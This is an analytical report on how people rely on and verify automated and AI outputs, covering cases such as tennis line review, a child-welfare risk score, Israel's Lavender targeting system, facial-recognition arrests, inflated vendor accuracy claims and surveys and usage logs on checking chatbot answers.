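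The comparison between periods is less reliable, because the tour did not introduce review at randomly chosen tournaments. In the full data, the changes on the two sides of the line differ by 14.5 points. The difference falls to 10.2 points among tournaments observed both with and without review, and this smaller difference could be due to chance (p = 0.152).

| Errors per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line | Without review | With review, before challenges | With review, after challenges |
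|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Wrongly called out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

Almog and colleagues found no overall sign that tennis officials took less care when they knew a machine could catch their mistakes. After adjustment for differences between matches, the officials' own error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that could be due to chance. But on serves landing within 20 millimeters of the line, their error rate rose by 7.3 points from about 32%.

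Players rarely ran out of challenges, but their challenges corrected only 34% of the wrong "in" calls and 22% of the wrong "out" calls. They may not have noticed the other errors, or they may have been saving challenges for more important points.

### Child-welfare staff who saw wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each family from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home or that someone will report the family again. A software fault then fed the tool zeros in place of some of the families' records, so workers saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared these scores with those the tool would have given with the right data.

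The workers had a risk score for each family, not an accuracy rate for the tool. The county learned of the fault only later. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool flagged the case as a "mandatory" investigation, which a worker could overrule only with a supervisor's approval. Workers could always consult the original records and the caller's account.

The workers did use the tool. Before it existed, they investigated 58% of the families that it would have flagged, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they often didn't follow its errors. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. They were about as likely to investigate families who should have had a mandatory flag whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

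The investigations suggest that the workers were right. Among investigated families in the 11 to 15 range, social workers accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were understated, compared with 15% of the others. This is useful evidence because the corrected score is only a prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a decision was good.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the families with a mistaken mandatory flag, compared with 66% of all flagged families. Below the highest scores, they treated families with overstated scores much like those with correct ones. The chemical-plant participants were similarly more careful to avoid missing a fault than to avoid needless rework. Workers also needed a supervisor's approval to overrule a mandatory flag, which may have discouraged some from trying.

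Unlike many users of automated systems, these workers had learned to do the job before the tool arrived, and they could see the correct records that the tool was missing. They also gave the score limited weight, which would have protected them from its errors even if they hadn't recognized that a particular score was wrong.

Catching individual errors apparently didn't lead the workers to find the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have found it if the tool had shown the data behind each score, but that they might then have trusted that display and stopped opening the original records. They also praise the county for disclosing the fault, which few organizations do. An office that is unusually open about its mistakes may also be better than most at catching them, so these results may not be typical.

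### What reported failures can show

The tennis and child-welfare data include decisions that went well. Journalists and courts usually hear about a decision only because something went wrong. Their cases can prove that people sometimes act on outputs without checking them, but are weak evidence of how often this happens.

Suppose we know of eight people whom police wrongly arrested after accepting a computer's match without checking it, and that no other such arrests occurred. Police then skipped the check about 80 times if one match in ten is wrong, or about 8,000 times if one in a thousand is. We also rarely hear about officers who checked a wrong match and dropped it, because there is no victim or lawsuit.

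### Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), a report for +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the officers, it marked as many as 37,000 people, and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. They knew it made errors in about 10% of cases. Early in the war, the army let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

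That check would catch an error only if the system had marked a woman, so a man with no connection to a militant group would pass. If the 10% rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. By the break-even rule, a one in ten chance of killing the wrong person, often at home with his family, would justify a far longer check.

The Israeli news site Ynetnews, summarizing an account in the Guardian, reports that an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and concluded that the system was 90% accurate. The army then reportedly approved its extensive use. If the unit sampled people whom Lavender had marked, the figure is a positive predictive value, which is the right kind of rate for this decision. A source quoted in ScheerPost's *IDF Allowed 100 Civilian Deaths for Every Hamas Official Targeted* (2024) said that officers "did checks"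 on the machine at first, which suggests that they were less strict later.

The 90% figure may also be wrong. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, it isn't clear how the army conducted its internal checks. Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain in an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, that Lavender gave everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and everyone above a chosen threshold became a target. Lowering the threshold would add people with weaker evidence against them, so a rate measured at one threshold could overstate the accuracy at a lower one.

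Israel's military, the IDF, disputes much of this. In a statement to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify militants and said the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed targets. This contradicts the officers' description. The IDF also said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. The two accounts of how targets were checked could both be true, since the IDF was describing what its rules require and the officers were describing what they did. The defense think tank RUSI cautions in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders can't fully test the reported claims without access to the military's systems.

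Later accounts add some support but don't settle the error rate. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) introduce their documentary, which is based on anonymous interviews with 24 soldiers. They had already published some of this testimony in articles, so the film may not independently confirm the Lavender report.

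The documentary offers some evidence on why officers might accept known errors. One officer, asked why he had cleared strikes on homes where he knew families were present, replied, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." Another officer, quoted by Ynetnews, described constant pressure to provide more targets. In the opinion essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that the government wanted destruction on a scale that the army's existing procedures couldn't sustain, and that AI made this possible.

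If this is right, the officers using Lavender knew its accuracy rate, and their superiors had decided that it was good enough. Lavender is therefore a poor example of people misunderstanding an accuracy rate or lacking the attention to check, and explaining the figure more clearly would not have changed the superiors' decision.

### Police arrests after a facial recognition match

Police use facial recognition to compare a suspect's image with a database of photographs. In the United States, a match alone is not supposed to be enough for an arrest. Officers need probable cause and corroborating evidence, according to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*.

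The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) investigated how police use facial recognition in practice. According to a summary by Fortune (2025), 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by facial recognition with no other evidence against them. In most cases, police had not collected basic information such as alibis, and had ignored contradictory evidence, even DNA.

It is unclear how accurate the officers thought the software was. The newspaper's description of the project on the Online Journalism Awards' page for *Arrested by AI* mentions "zero scientific testing on the reliability of these tools". Biometric Update reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does test the algorithms, and that it found most of them misidentify women, older people and people of color more often than others, although the best show very small differences. But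 an algorithm's test results don't show how often a match leads police to the right person, which also depends on image quality and on whether the culprit is in the database.

Some officers did look for confirmation, but of a kind that added little evidence. According to the Slashdot summary *Arrested by AI* (2025), police relied on problematic witness statements in six of the known wrongful arrests. Facial recognition picks out someone who looks like the culprit. If police then show a witness that person's photograph, the witness may recognize the same resemblance, so the two identifications are not independent. Radiologists made a similar mistake when they treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

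The Post found eight wrongful arrests. Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025) reports the Post's warning that these are probably a small sample, because most departments don't have to disclose when they use the software. According to Biometric Update, officers often worded their reports to obscure its use. Two police departments paid settlements of $300,000, and people described losing jobs and falling behind on loans.

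A later list on the website of the ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, has more than a dozen wrongful arrests, including one in July and one in August 2025. Such arrests evidently continued despite the publicity. A longer list could reflect wider use of the software, better reporting or less careful policing, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

### An immigration app described as definitive

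US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from a photograph or fingerprints. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, a leaked email told officers to use it on people whose identity they didn't know. 404 Media reports that ICE told lawmakers the app gives a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. In practice, ICE has presented the app's results as 100% accurate rather than as probabilities.

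US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which developed the app, is more cautious about facial recognition. In a joint letter, the privacy organization EPIC (2025) and other groups point out that CBP does not treat a facial recognition result as definitive and checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match. Officers in two agencies of the same department could therefore have different instructions about whether to check the same doubtful match.

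The person being scanned can do little to correct a mistake. ICE does not let people decline the scan, according to a government document described in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. If officers are also allowed to disregard a birth certificate, they can reject the evidence most likely to reveal an error.

According to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), the app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. If it compared a face with all of them and wrongly matched only one image in a million, it would produce about 1,200 false matches.

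404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes a CBP official's testimony about a woman whom officers had detained during a 2025 raid in Oregon. The officers used ICE's facial recognition app on her, and it returned two different names, both wrong. The app has also come up in a federal court case in Oregon, where testimony and court findings indicate that a facial recognition tool and a map-based app contributed to street arrests, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*.

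Facia (2026), a facial recognition company, cites Illinois court documents stating that the app has been used more than 100,000 times. One confirmed failure among so many uses gives almost no information about the error rate, but it does show that the results aren't definitive. The officers in Oregon could tell this without a birth certificate, because the app returned two different names for one woman and at least one had to be wrong.

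## Audits of the stated figures themselves

An Israeli intelligence unit reportedly got Lavender's 90% accuracy figure by checking a sample of its predictions, but outsiders can't repeat that check. Regulators, researchers and customers have examined the published figures for some commercial systems. In two of the best-documented cases, the figure came from a real test, but the test didn't measure what buyers needed to know.

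### A detector sold as 98% accurate

Until June 2024, the Arizona company Workado advertised software that it said could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98.3% accuracy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated the claim. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% figure was a result on academic text.

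The students had also published results for other kinds of text. On a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written text. Workado sold the detector mainly to marketers, students and other writers, at one point for $49 a month. The FTC could compare the advertisement with results already on the internet without running its own test, as could any customer who knew which model the product used.

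When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave 53% as the model's accuracy on general text, and an official compared the product to a coin toss. But 53% is the model's sensitivity, the share of AI-written text it flagged. If both figures come from the same test and half of the text was human-written, the model left about 96% of the human text unflagged, while a coin toss would have left 50%. The comparison is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will be caught, but misleading for someone who wants to know how often the detector flags human writing.

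The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in August 2025, states that Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The company must have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. It must also post a description of that evidence within a day of making the claim, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025).

### An error rate below one in 100,000

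Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company and called its metrics "likely inaccurate", but the announcement did not include a measured rate.

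The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that Pieces paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing. The company said it had stated its rate accurately and that the industry had no common way of classifying such errors by severity. That reply gives buyers a reason to be careful, because a company that decides which errors are severe has a lot of control over the rate. Under the agreement, Pieces must explain what its metrics mean and how it calculates them.

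The claim would also take a great deal of work to check. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 outputs, a hospital would have to examine about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. At five minutes per output, that would take 25,000 hours.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it is easier to treat when caught early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that warns staff which patients are at risk, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* cites a Wired report that Epic told customers the model was highly accurate, although nobody had independently validated it.

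Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospitals had licensed the model, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that the AUC was 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and the patient had sepsis in 843 (12%) of them. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

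Much of the gap comes from different definitions of success. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that didn't matter to patients. A hospital buys an early warning system to find cases its doctors haven't yet noticed, so the Michigan test seems much closer to what a buyer needs to know.

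Later work supports this reading. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Epic's sepsis model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests of the first model varied between hospitals, from 0.47 to 0.83, so Epic's figure did hold in some places.

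Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. This time the results broadly matched the company's stated AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. The table shows the results when each health system set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

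| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Even though the stated figure was confirmed, at least 74% of alerts at every site were wrong. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because fewer of its patients had sepsis. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon, about half of its alerts would have been right. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients before using it, so a hospital that skips this step can't assume it will get similar results.

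### How universities used Turnitin's false-positive rate

Turnitin, which sells plagiarism software to universities, added an AI-text detector in April 2023 and said it wrongly flagged about 1% of human-written papers. Vanderbilt University multiplied this rate by the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before, got about 750 wrongly flagged papers, and switched the detector off that August (Vanderbilt University, 2023, *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector*). Washington State University's vice provost made the same calculation for 148,547 papers and got almost 1,485 (Davis, 2026, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*). Both universities mentioned doubts about the 1% figure but used it unadjusted. Davis took it from another university's library guide, not from Turnitin.

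These totals slightly overstate the false flags, because some of the papers were presumably AI-written. They also don't show how likely a particular flag is to be wrong, but Turnitin's records allow a rough estimate. According to Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023), the detector had marked 10.3% of 65 million papers as at least 20% AI-written. If it wrongly flags 1% of human-written papers, false flags make up at most 1% of all papers, or about a tenth of the flagged ones. If it wrongly flags 4%, they could make up almost four tenths of the flagged ones.

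As with the fraud detector, how often a flag is right at a single university depends on the base rate, the share of papers that are AI-written, which the university doesn't know. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026) describes a calculation from *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) for a detector that catches 90% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The detector's flags are right about 48% of the time if 1% of papers are AI-written, and about 96% of the time if 20% are.

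Turnitin (2023) reports that it tested its figure further by running 800,000 papers written before ChatGPT's release through the detector, and found a false-positive rate below 1% for documents marked as more than 20% AI-written. It found more false positives among scores below 20% and added a warning to those scores, but K-12 Dive noted that it didn't publish their false-positive rate.

Turnitin also gave a sentence-level rate of about 4%, which it described first as the chance that the detector highlights a human-written sentence and then, incompatibly, as the chance that a highlighted sentence is human-written. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences are AI-written, and the detector highlights all of them along with 4% of the 900 human-written sentences. Then 36 of the 136 highlighted sentences, or 26%, are human-written. In this example, even a teacher who read the statement carefully couldn't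 tell whether to expect 4% or 26% of the highlighted sentences to be human-written.

Some universities tested Turnitin's AI detector themselves. Staff at St. Joseph's University found it 50 to 75% accurate, and the university removed it, according to The Hawk's *University removes AI detection feature from Turnitin*. Mount Royal University reports that the University of Waterloo dropped the detector after a test in which it marked human writing as 100% AI-generated. Neither account gives the number of papers tested, so these results are weak evidence of the detector's accuracy.

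Many others kept the detector. Turnitin said in July 2023 that almost 98% of its client institutions had it enabled. That figure is weak evidence of how they judged the detector, because Turnitin had turned it on with less than a day's notice and at first gave them no way to turn it off. The California State University system made a clearer choice by paying an extra $163,000 for it in 2025, according to Local News Matters (2025).

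### Why buyers seldom check the rate

To measure accuracy, a buyer needs cases with known answers. These are hard to get for sepsis, because someone has to review patients' records and experts disagree about the definition. For AI-written text, some of these cases are easier to get. A university could run 1,000 essays from before 2022 through a detector and estimate a 1% false-positive rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. But this wouldn't measure how many AI-written papers the detector misses, and privacy rules may prevent the university from uploading the essays.

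Most of a test's benefit also goes to others who didn't pay for it. Suppose a test costs 50,000 units and the result is worth 5,000 to each of 100 hospitals. Together they would gain 500,000, but no hospital would pay for the test alone. Academic researchers partly solve this problem because they get credit for publishing, and Michigan's hospitals had such researchers. But a published result may not apply to another hospital or to the next version of the software. In *A brief update*, Mills, a teacher who still uses AI detection, calls for compulsory independent testing that covers updates, because companies keep changing their systems.

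That leaves the supplier, which has the data and money to run tests but also profits from a high figure. It can produce one without lying by choosing an easy test set, a generous definition of success or the best of several results. Users are unlikely to notice an inflated figure from experience, because people who act on outputs without checking them rarely see the errors.

### Whether a buyer may simply believe the figure

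Someone who can't test a figure has to decide whether to take the supplier's word for it. Philosophers disagree about what justifies believing what other people say. Tyler Burge argued in *Content Preservation* (1993) that people may accept what others present as true unless they have stronger reasons not to. He reasoned that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources normally aim at the truth. Elizabeth Fricker rejected this default right in *Against Gullibility* (1994), arguing that a hearer must always assess whether the speaker is sincere and competent, even if only quickly and barely consciously.

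On Burge's view, a benefits officer who reads "90% accurate" in a brochure may believe it at first. The supplier's financial interest is a reason for doubt, but it may not be strong enough on its own, since every seller has such an interest and many of their claims are true. Fricker's view requires the officer to have some evidence that the supplier is honest and able to measure accuracy properly. A published test method, an outside validation or a regulator that punishes false claims would help.

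Critics of views like Fricker's object that we could never assess most of the people we learned from, especially as children. This objection is weaker for a hospital or a government office, which can demand a test report before it signs a contract. An individual officer is less able to do this and may reasonably assume that the employer has. But the employer may be assuming that other buyers have, and a figure gains no evidence when ten organizations repeat it.

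The sepsis case raises a problem that neither view solves. A hospital could have been fully justified in believing that Epic's model scored 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own test. But Epic's honesty and competence don't guarantee that the model would do as well at finding unnoticed sepsis among the hospital's own patients. Buyers therefore need to know how the supplier measured the figure, even if they trust the supplier completely.

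### Duties to disclose accuracy

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some of this information. Under Articles 13 and 15, makers of "high-risk" systems must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, along with the metrics and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups of people. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits, so it would probably cover the fraud detector.

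Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and immigration authorities.

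The EU's AI Act does not prescribe one accuracy metric, and most makers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. A supplier could therefore probably declare 90% overall accuracy without saying how often a flag is right at the buyer's base rate. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A supplier may therefore not be bound by them yet.

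Since January 2025, a US federal rule has required makers of certified health-record software to give users details of the predictive models they supply, including how the maker tested each model and how well it performed. If nobody has validated a model on outside data, the maker need only say so. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these requirements.

A separate law exempts some clinical decision software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. A doctor who can see the reasons for a recommendation may catch a mistake in it, but still won't know how often the software is wrong.

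There is little direct evidence on whether clinicians or officials read accuracy disclosures. In a study of consumer software, *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visits to online sellers and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the license agreement. A hospital's purchasing staff have more reason to read a test report than a shopper has to read a license. But in Turnitin's experience, even educators who knew its figures struggled to interpret them.

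Organizations may also keep using a system after a critical test becomes public. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organizations were still using Epic's original sepsis model, according to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them locally, though some of these organizations may have tested the model on their own patients and found that it worked well enough.

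## Surveys and usage records on checking

Most people who use generative AI say they check its output at least some of the time. Browsing records and chatbot conversations show much less checking. The gap is partly due to what researchers ask and count, and partly due to checks that the records don't capture.

### What people say they do

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), of Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. The sample matched the census on age, gender, race, region and income. 70% of respondents said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said rarely and 2% said never. People who used generative AI were about as aware of its mistakes as people who didn't.

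Kelley and colleagues then asked, in an open-ended question, whether people check the results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a relevant answer, 669 (75%) said they check at least some of the time, including 117 who said they always do, while 216 said they check rarely or never. The number of people who answered almost equals the number who use generative AI, so the 75% probably describes users rather than the whole public. The question also came straight after two about AI's mistakes, which may have prompted some people to say they check.

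Many people said they check because they know AI makes mistakes or have seen one, such as a reference that didn't exist. Others check when the topic is important, when their employer requires it, or when an error would embarrass them. People who don't check said that they use AI only for unimportant tasks, that they trust it, or that checking defeats the purpose. "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step," one wrote. Another checked at first but stopped once they trusted the answers. That person may now be slow to notice if the answers get worse.

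About a quarter of the answers described comparing the output with other sources, usually through a search engine. Some people open the links that the AI provides, ask a second AI tool or consult an expert. Another 11% of the answers described checking when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what the person already knows. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit fails when the only errors are hard to spot.

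### Confidence and effort at work

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who use generative AI at work every week to describe real tasks they had done with it. The participants gave 936 usable examples and reported thinking critically in 59% of them. "Critical thinking" here includes setting goals and rewording requests to the AI as well as checking. Participants had first read examples of critical thinking, such as verifying that code is accurate, which may have made them more likely than usual to recognize it in their own work.

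Participants rated their confidence on five-point scales. Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do a task was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking, while each extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds. The break-even rule predicts the first result. However, the survey did not measure whether the AI was more accurate on the tasks where participants trusted it, so it cannot show whether they were right to think less.

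Most participants said AI reduced the effort of thinking, but it seems to save people the least effort on evaluating and checking quality. For that kind of thinking, 55% of ratings were for less effort than without AI, and 16% were for more. For the other five kinds in the survey, such as recalling facts and breaking down a problem, between 69% and 79% of ratings were for less effort.

When participants explained why they had not thought critically, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 said the task was trivial, and 44 said they lacked time. A sales worker with a daily quota wrote that they "don't have much room to ponder over the result". Another 58 found the output hard to inspect, often because they didn't know the subject well enough.

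### How the question changes the answer

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Among employees who use AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, as did 76% of students who use AI. These results seem at first to contradict Kelley and colleagues.

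Employees were asked "At your work, how often have you…" followed by the item "Relied on AI output without evaluating the information". The 66% includes everyone who didn't answer "never", with 24% answering "rarely" and 42% answering "sometimes", "often" or "very often". An employee who skipped the check once in a year of careful work would count toward both the 66% and the 75% who told Kelley and colleagues that they check.

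The same survey asked employees how often they "verify the accuracy of AI output before using it", and fewer than one in ten said never. On average across this and four similar questions, about half said they engage critically with AI most of the time or always. One could therefore use this survey to report either that most employees fail to check or that nearly all do.

Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report careless or inappropriate use (63% versus 46%), even after Gillespie and colleagues accounted for how often employees used AI. Trained employees were also more likely to report regular critical engagement (53% versus 40%). Training may make people bolder, or it may help them recognize and admit to careless use. The survey can't separate these explanations.

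Warren and colleagues found similar ambivalence among American AI users. On average, people said they double-check answers to a moderate degree (3.4, where 3 is the midpoint) and neither agreed nor disagreed that "I don't fact-check AI responses unless the information seems obviously false" (3.1). Only 39% said that a high-stakes subject prompts them to double-check, which is surprisingly low because both the break-even rule and rational inattention predict more checking when errors are more serious.

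### What the records show

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing records from 900 American adults who agreed to let an app track them. In March 2025 they made 68,879 Google searches, and 12,593 of these produced an AI summary above the usual results. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

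The difference between 8% and 15% doesn't prove that summaries stop people from clicking, because Google shows summaries more often for questions and long searches. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so it may have misclassified some. These problems hardly matter for the 1% figure because it is so low. About 520 of the 900 people saw at least one summary that month, and together they clicked summary links roughly 126 times, so at most about a quarter of them opened a cited source.

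Scrutiny is more visible in chatbot conversations. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to release for research. They used a language model to classify 368,644 user replies to answers containing a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. A human reviewer checked a sample and agreed with about nine in ten of the model's labels.

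This is a share of replies, so it leaves out users who read an answer and left, whether they accepted it or went to look it up. Some of the replies are also weak checks, such as "Are you sure?", which only asks again the system that may have made the mistake. Users often had little else to go on, because only 1.3% of the answers included a web address in their saved text. Somewhere between a fifth and a third of the answers invoked research, experts or another authority.

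Scrutiny also varied greatly between conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned or disputed the AI in over 70% of their replies. *The Decision to Verify* found an even sharper divide in an experiment that recorded which websites people opened while answering six questions with a chatbot available. Eighty-two participants consulted sources outside the AI for every question and 63 did so for none, with fewer in between. The average rate of checking may therefore be close to the actual rate for very few people.

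Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) measured 11 behaviors, including fact-checking, across thousands of conversations with its chatbot Claude. According to the technology news site The Decoder, users were less likely to question the output when Claude produced something finished, such as a document or a working program. According to gu-log's *Do You Actually Know How to Use AI?* (2026), fact-checking was 3.7 percentage points less common in these conversations, although users gave more detailed instructions. The polished appearance may have made users less careful. But people can also test a program by running it, which the conversation would not show.

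### Why surveys and records differ

The figures count different things, so they can't be compared directly.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | People who say they check at least some of the time | 75% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees using AI who say they have ever relied on output without evaluating it | 66% |
| Lee and colleagues | Work examples in which people report critical thinking | 59% |
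| Biswas and Lin | Replies that question or dispute a checkable answer | 28.7% |
| Pew Research Center | Visits to pages with an AI summary in which people click a link in it | 1% |

The share of people who check answers can be much higher than the share of answers that get checked. Suppose 100 people each get 40 answers in a month, and 75 of them check two answers each while the rest check none. Then 75% of people check at least some of the time, but the group checks under 4% of its answers. A survey could give the first figure and a usage log the second, and both would be correct.

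Many outputs need no checking. *WildClaims* (2025) estimates that between 18% and 51% of a sample of ChatGPT conversations contain factual claims that require verification, depending on the method. People could therefore check few outputs overall but a large share of those where an error would matter. The logs don't record what was at stake for each user.

People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are, which researchers call *social desirability bias*. Gillespie and colleagues kept their survey anonymous but still think it may understate careless use. The same bias would inflate the share of people who say they check. Memory could also inflate that share, because people remember a check that uncovered an error more easily than the many answers they accepted without checking.

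Usage records, by contrast, undercount checking because they miss checks made elsewhere. A person can compare an answer with a manual, ask a colleague, search on another device or rely on their own knowledge. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 114 participants described comparing output with outside sources or their own knowledge, while 23 described checking the sources the AI cited. If people who search the web behave similarly, Pew's count of clicks on cited links captures one of the less common ways to check. Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, based on answers from 129 people taking its courses, also found that people usually check output by comparing it with something external.

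Survey figures for how often people check are therefore probably too high and figures from usage records too low, but nobody knows by how much. To find out, researchers would need to record people's checking and also ask them about it, for the same outputs. Experiments with simulated process control came closer to this by recording which readings people looked at before they accepted a diagnosis.

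Research on chatbots rarely measures directly whether people check answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to AI systems that advise people on an organization's behalf, such as an airline's chatbot. It separates skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong) from verification (checking it) and reliance. By its classification, all 18 studies in the review examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. If people rely less on wrong answers after a change to the system, most of these studies can't show whether they checked more or just became warier of all answers.

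### General warnings about mistakes

Many chatbots carry a notice that AI can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that such warnings are among the easiest measures for organizations to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment they describe, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often with a warning as without one. In another, discrediting AI as a source made people more skeptical of it in general, but a specific piece of AI-generated misinformation influenced them just as much.

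Most people in the survey by Kelley and colleagues already knew that AI makes mistakes, so they would have learned little from a warning. Respondents also highlighted phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices. "AI can make mistakes" got 1.5 positive marks for every negative one, and "Verify the results" got 4. Kelley and colleagues advise companies to give people clear instructions for checking instead of repeating vague warnings. This advice is sensible, but the exercise measured which phrases people liked, and a popular instruction may not lead them to check more often.

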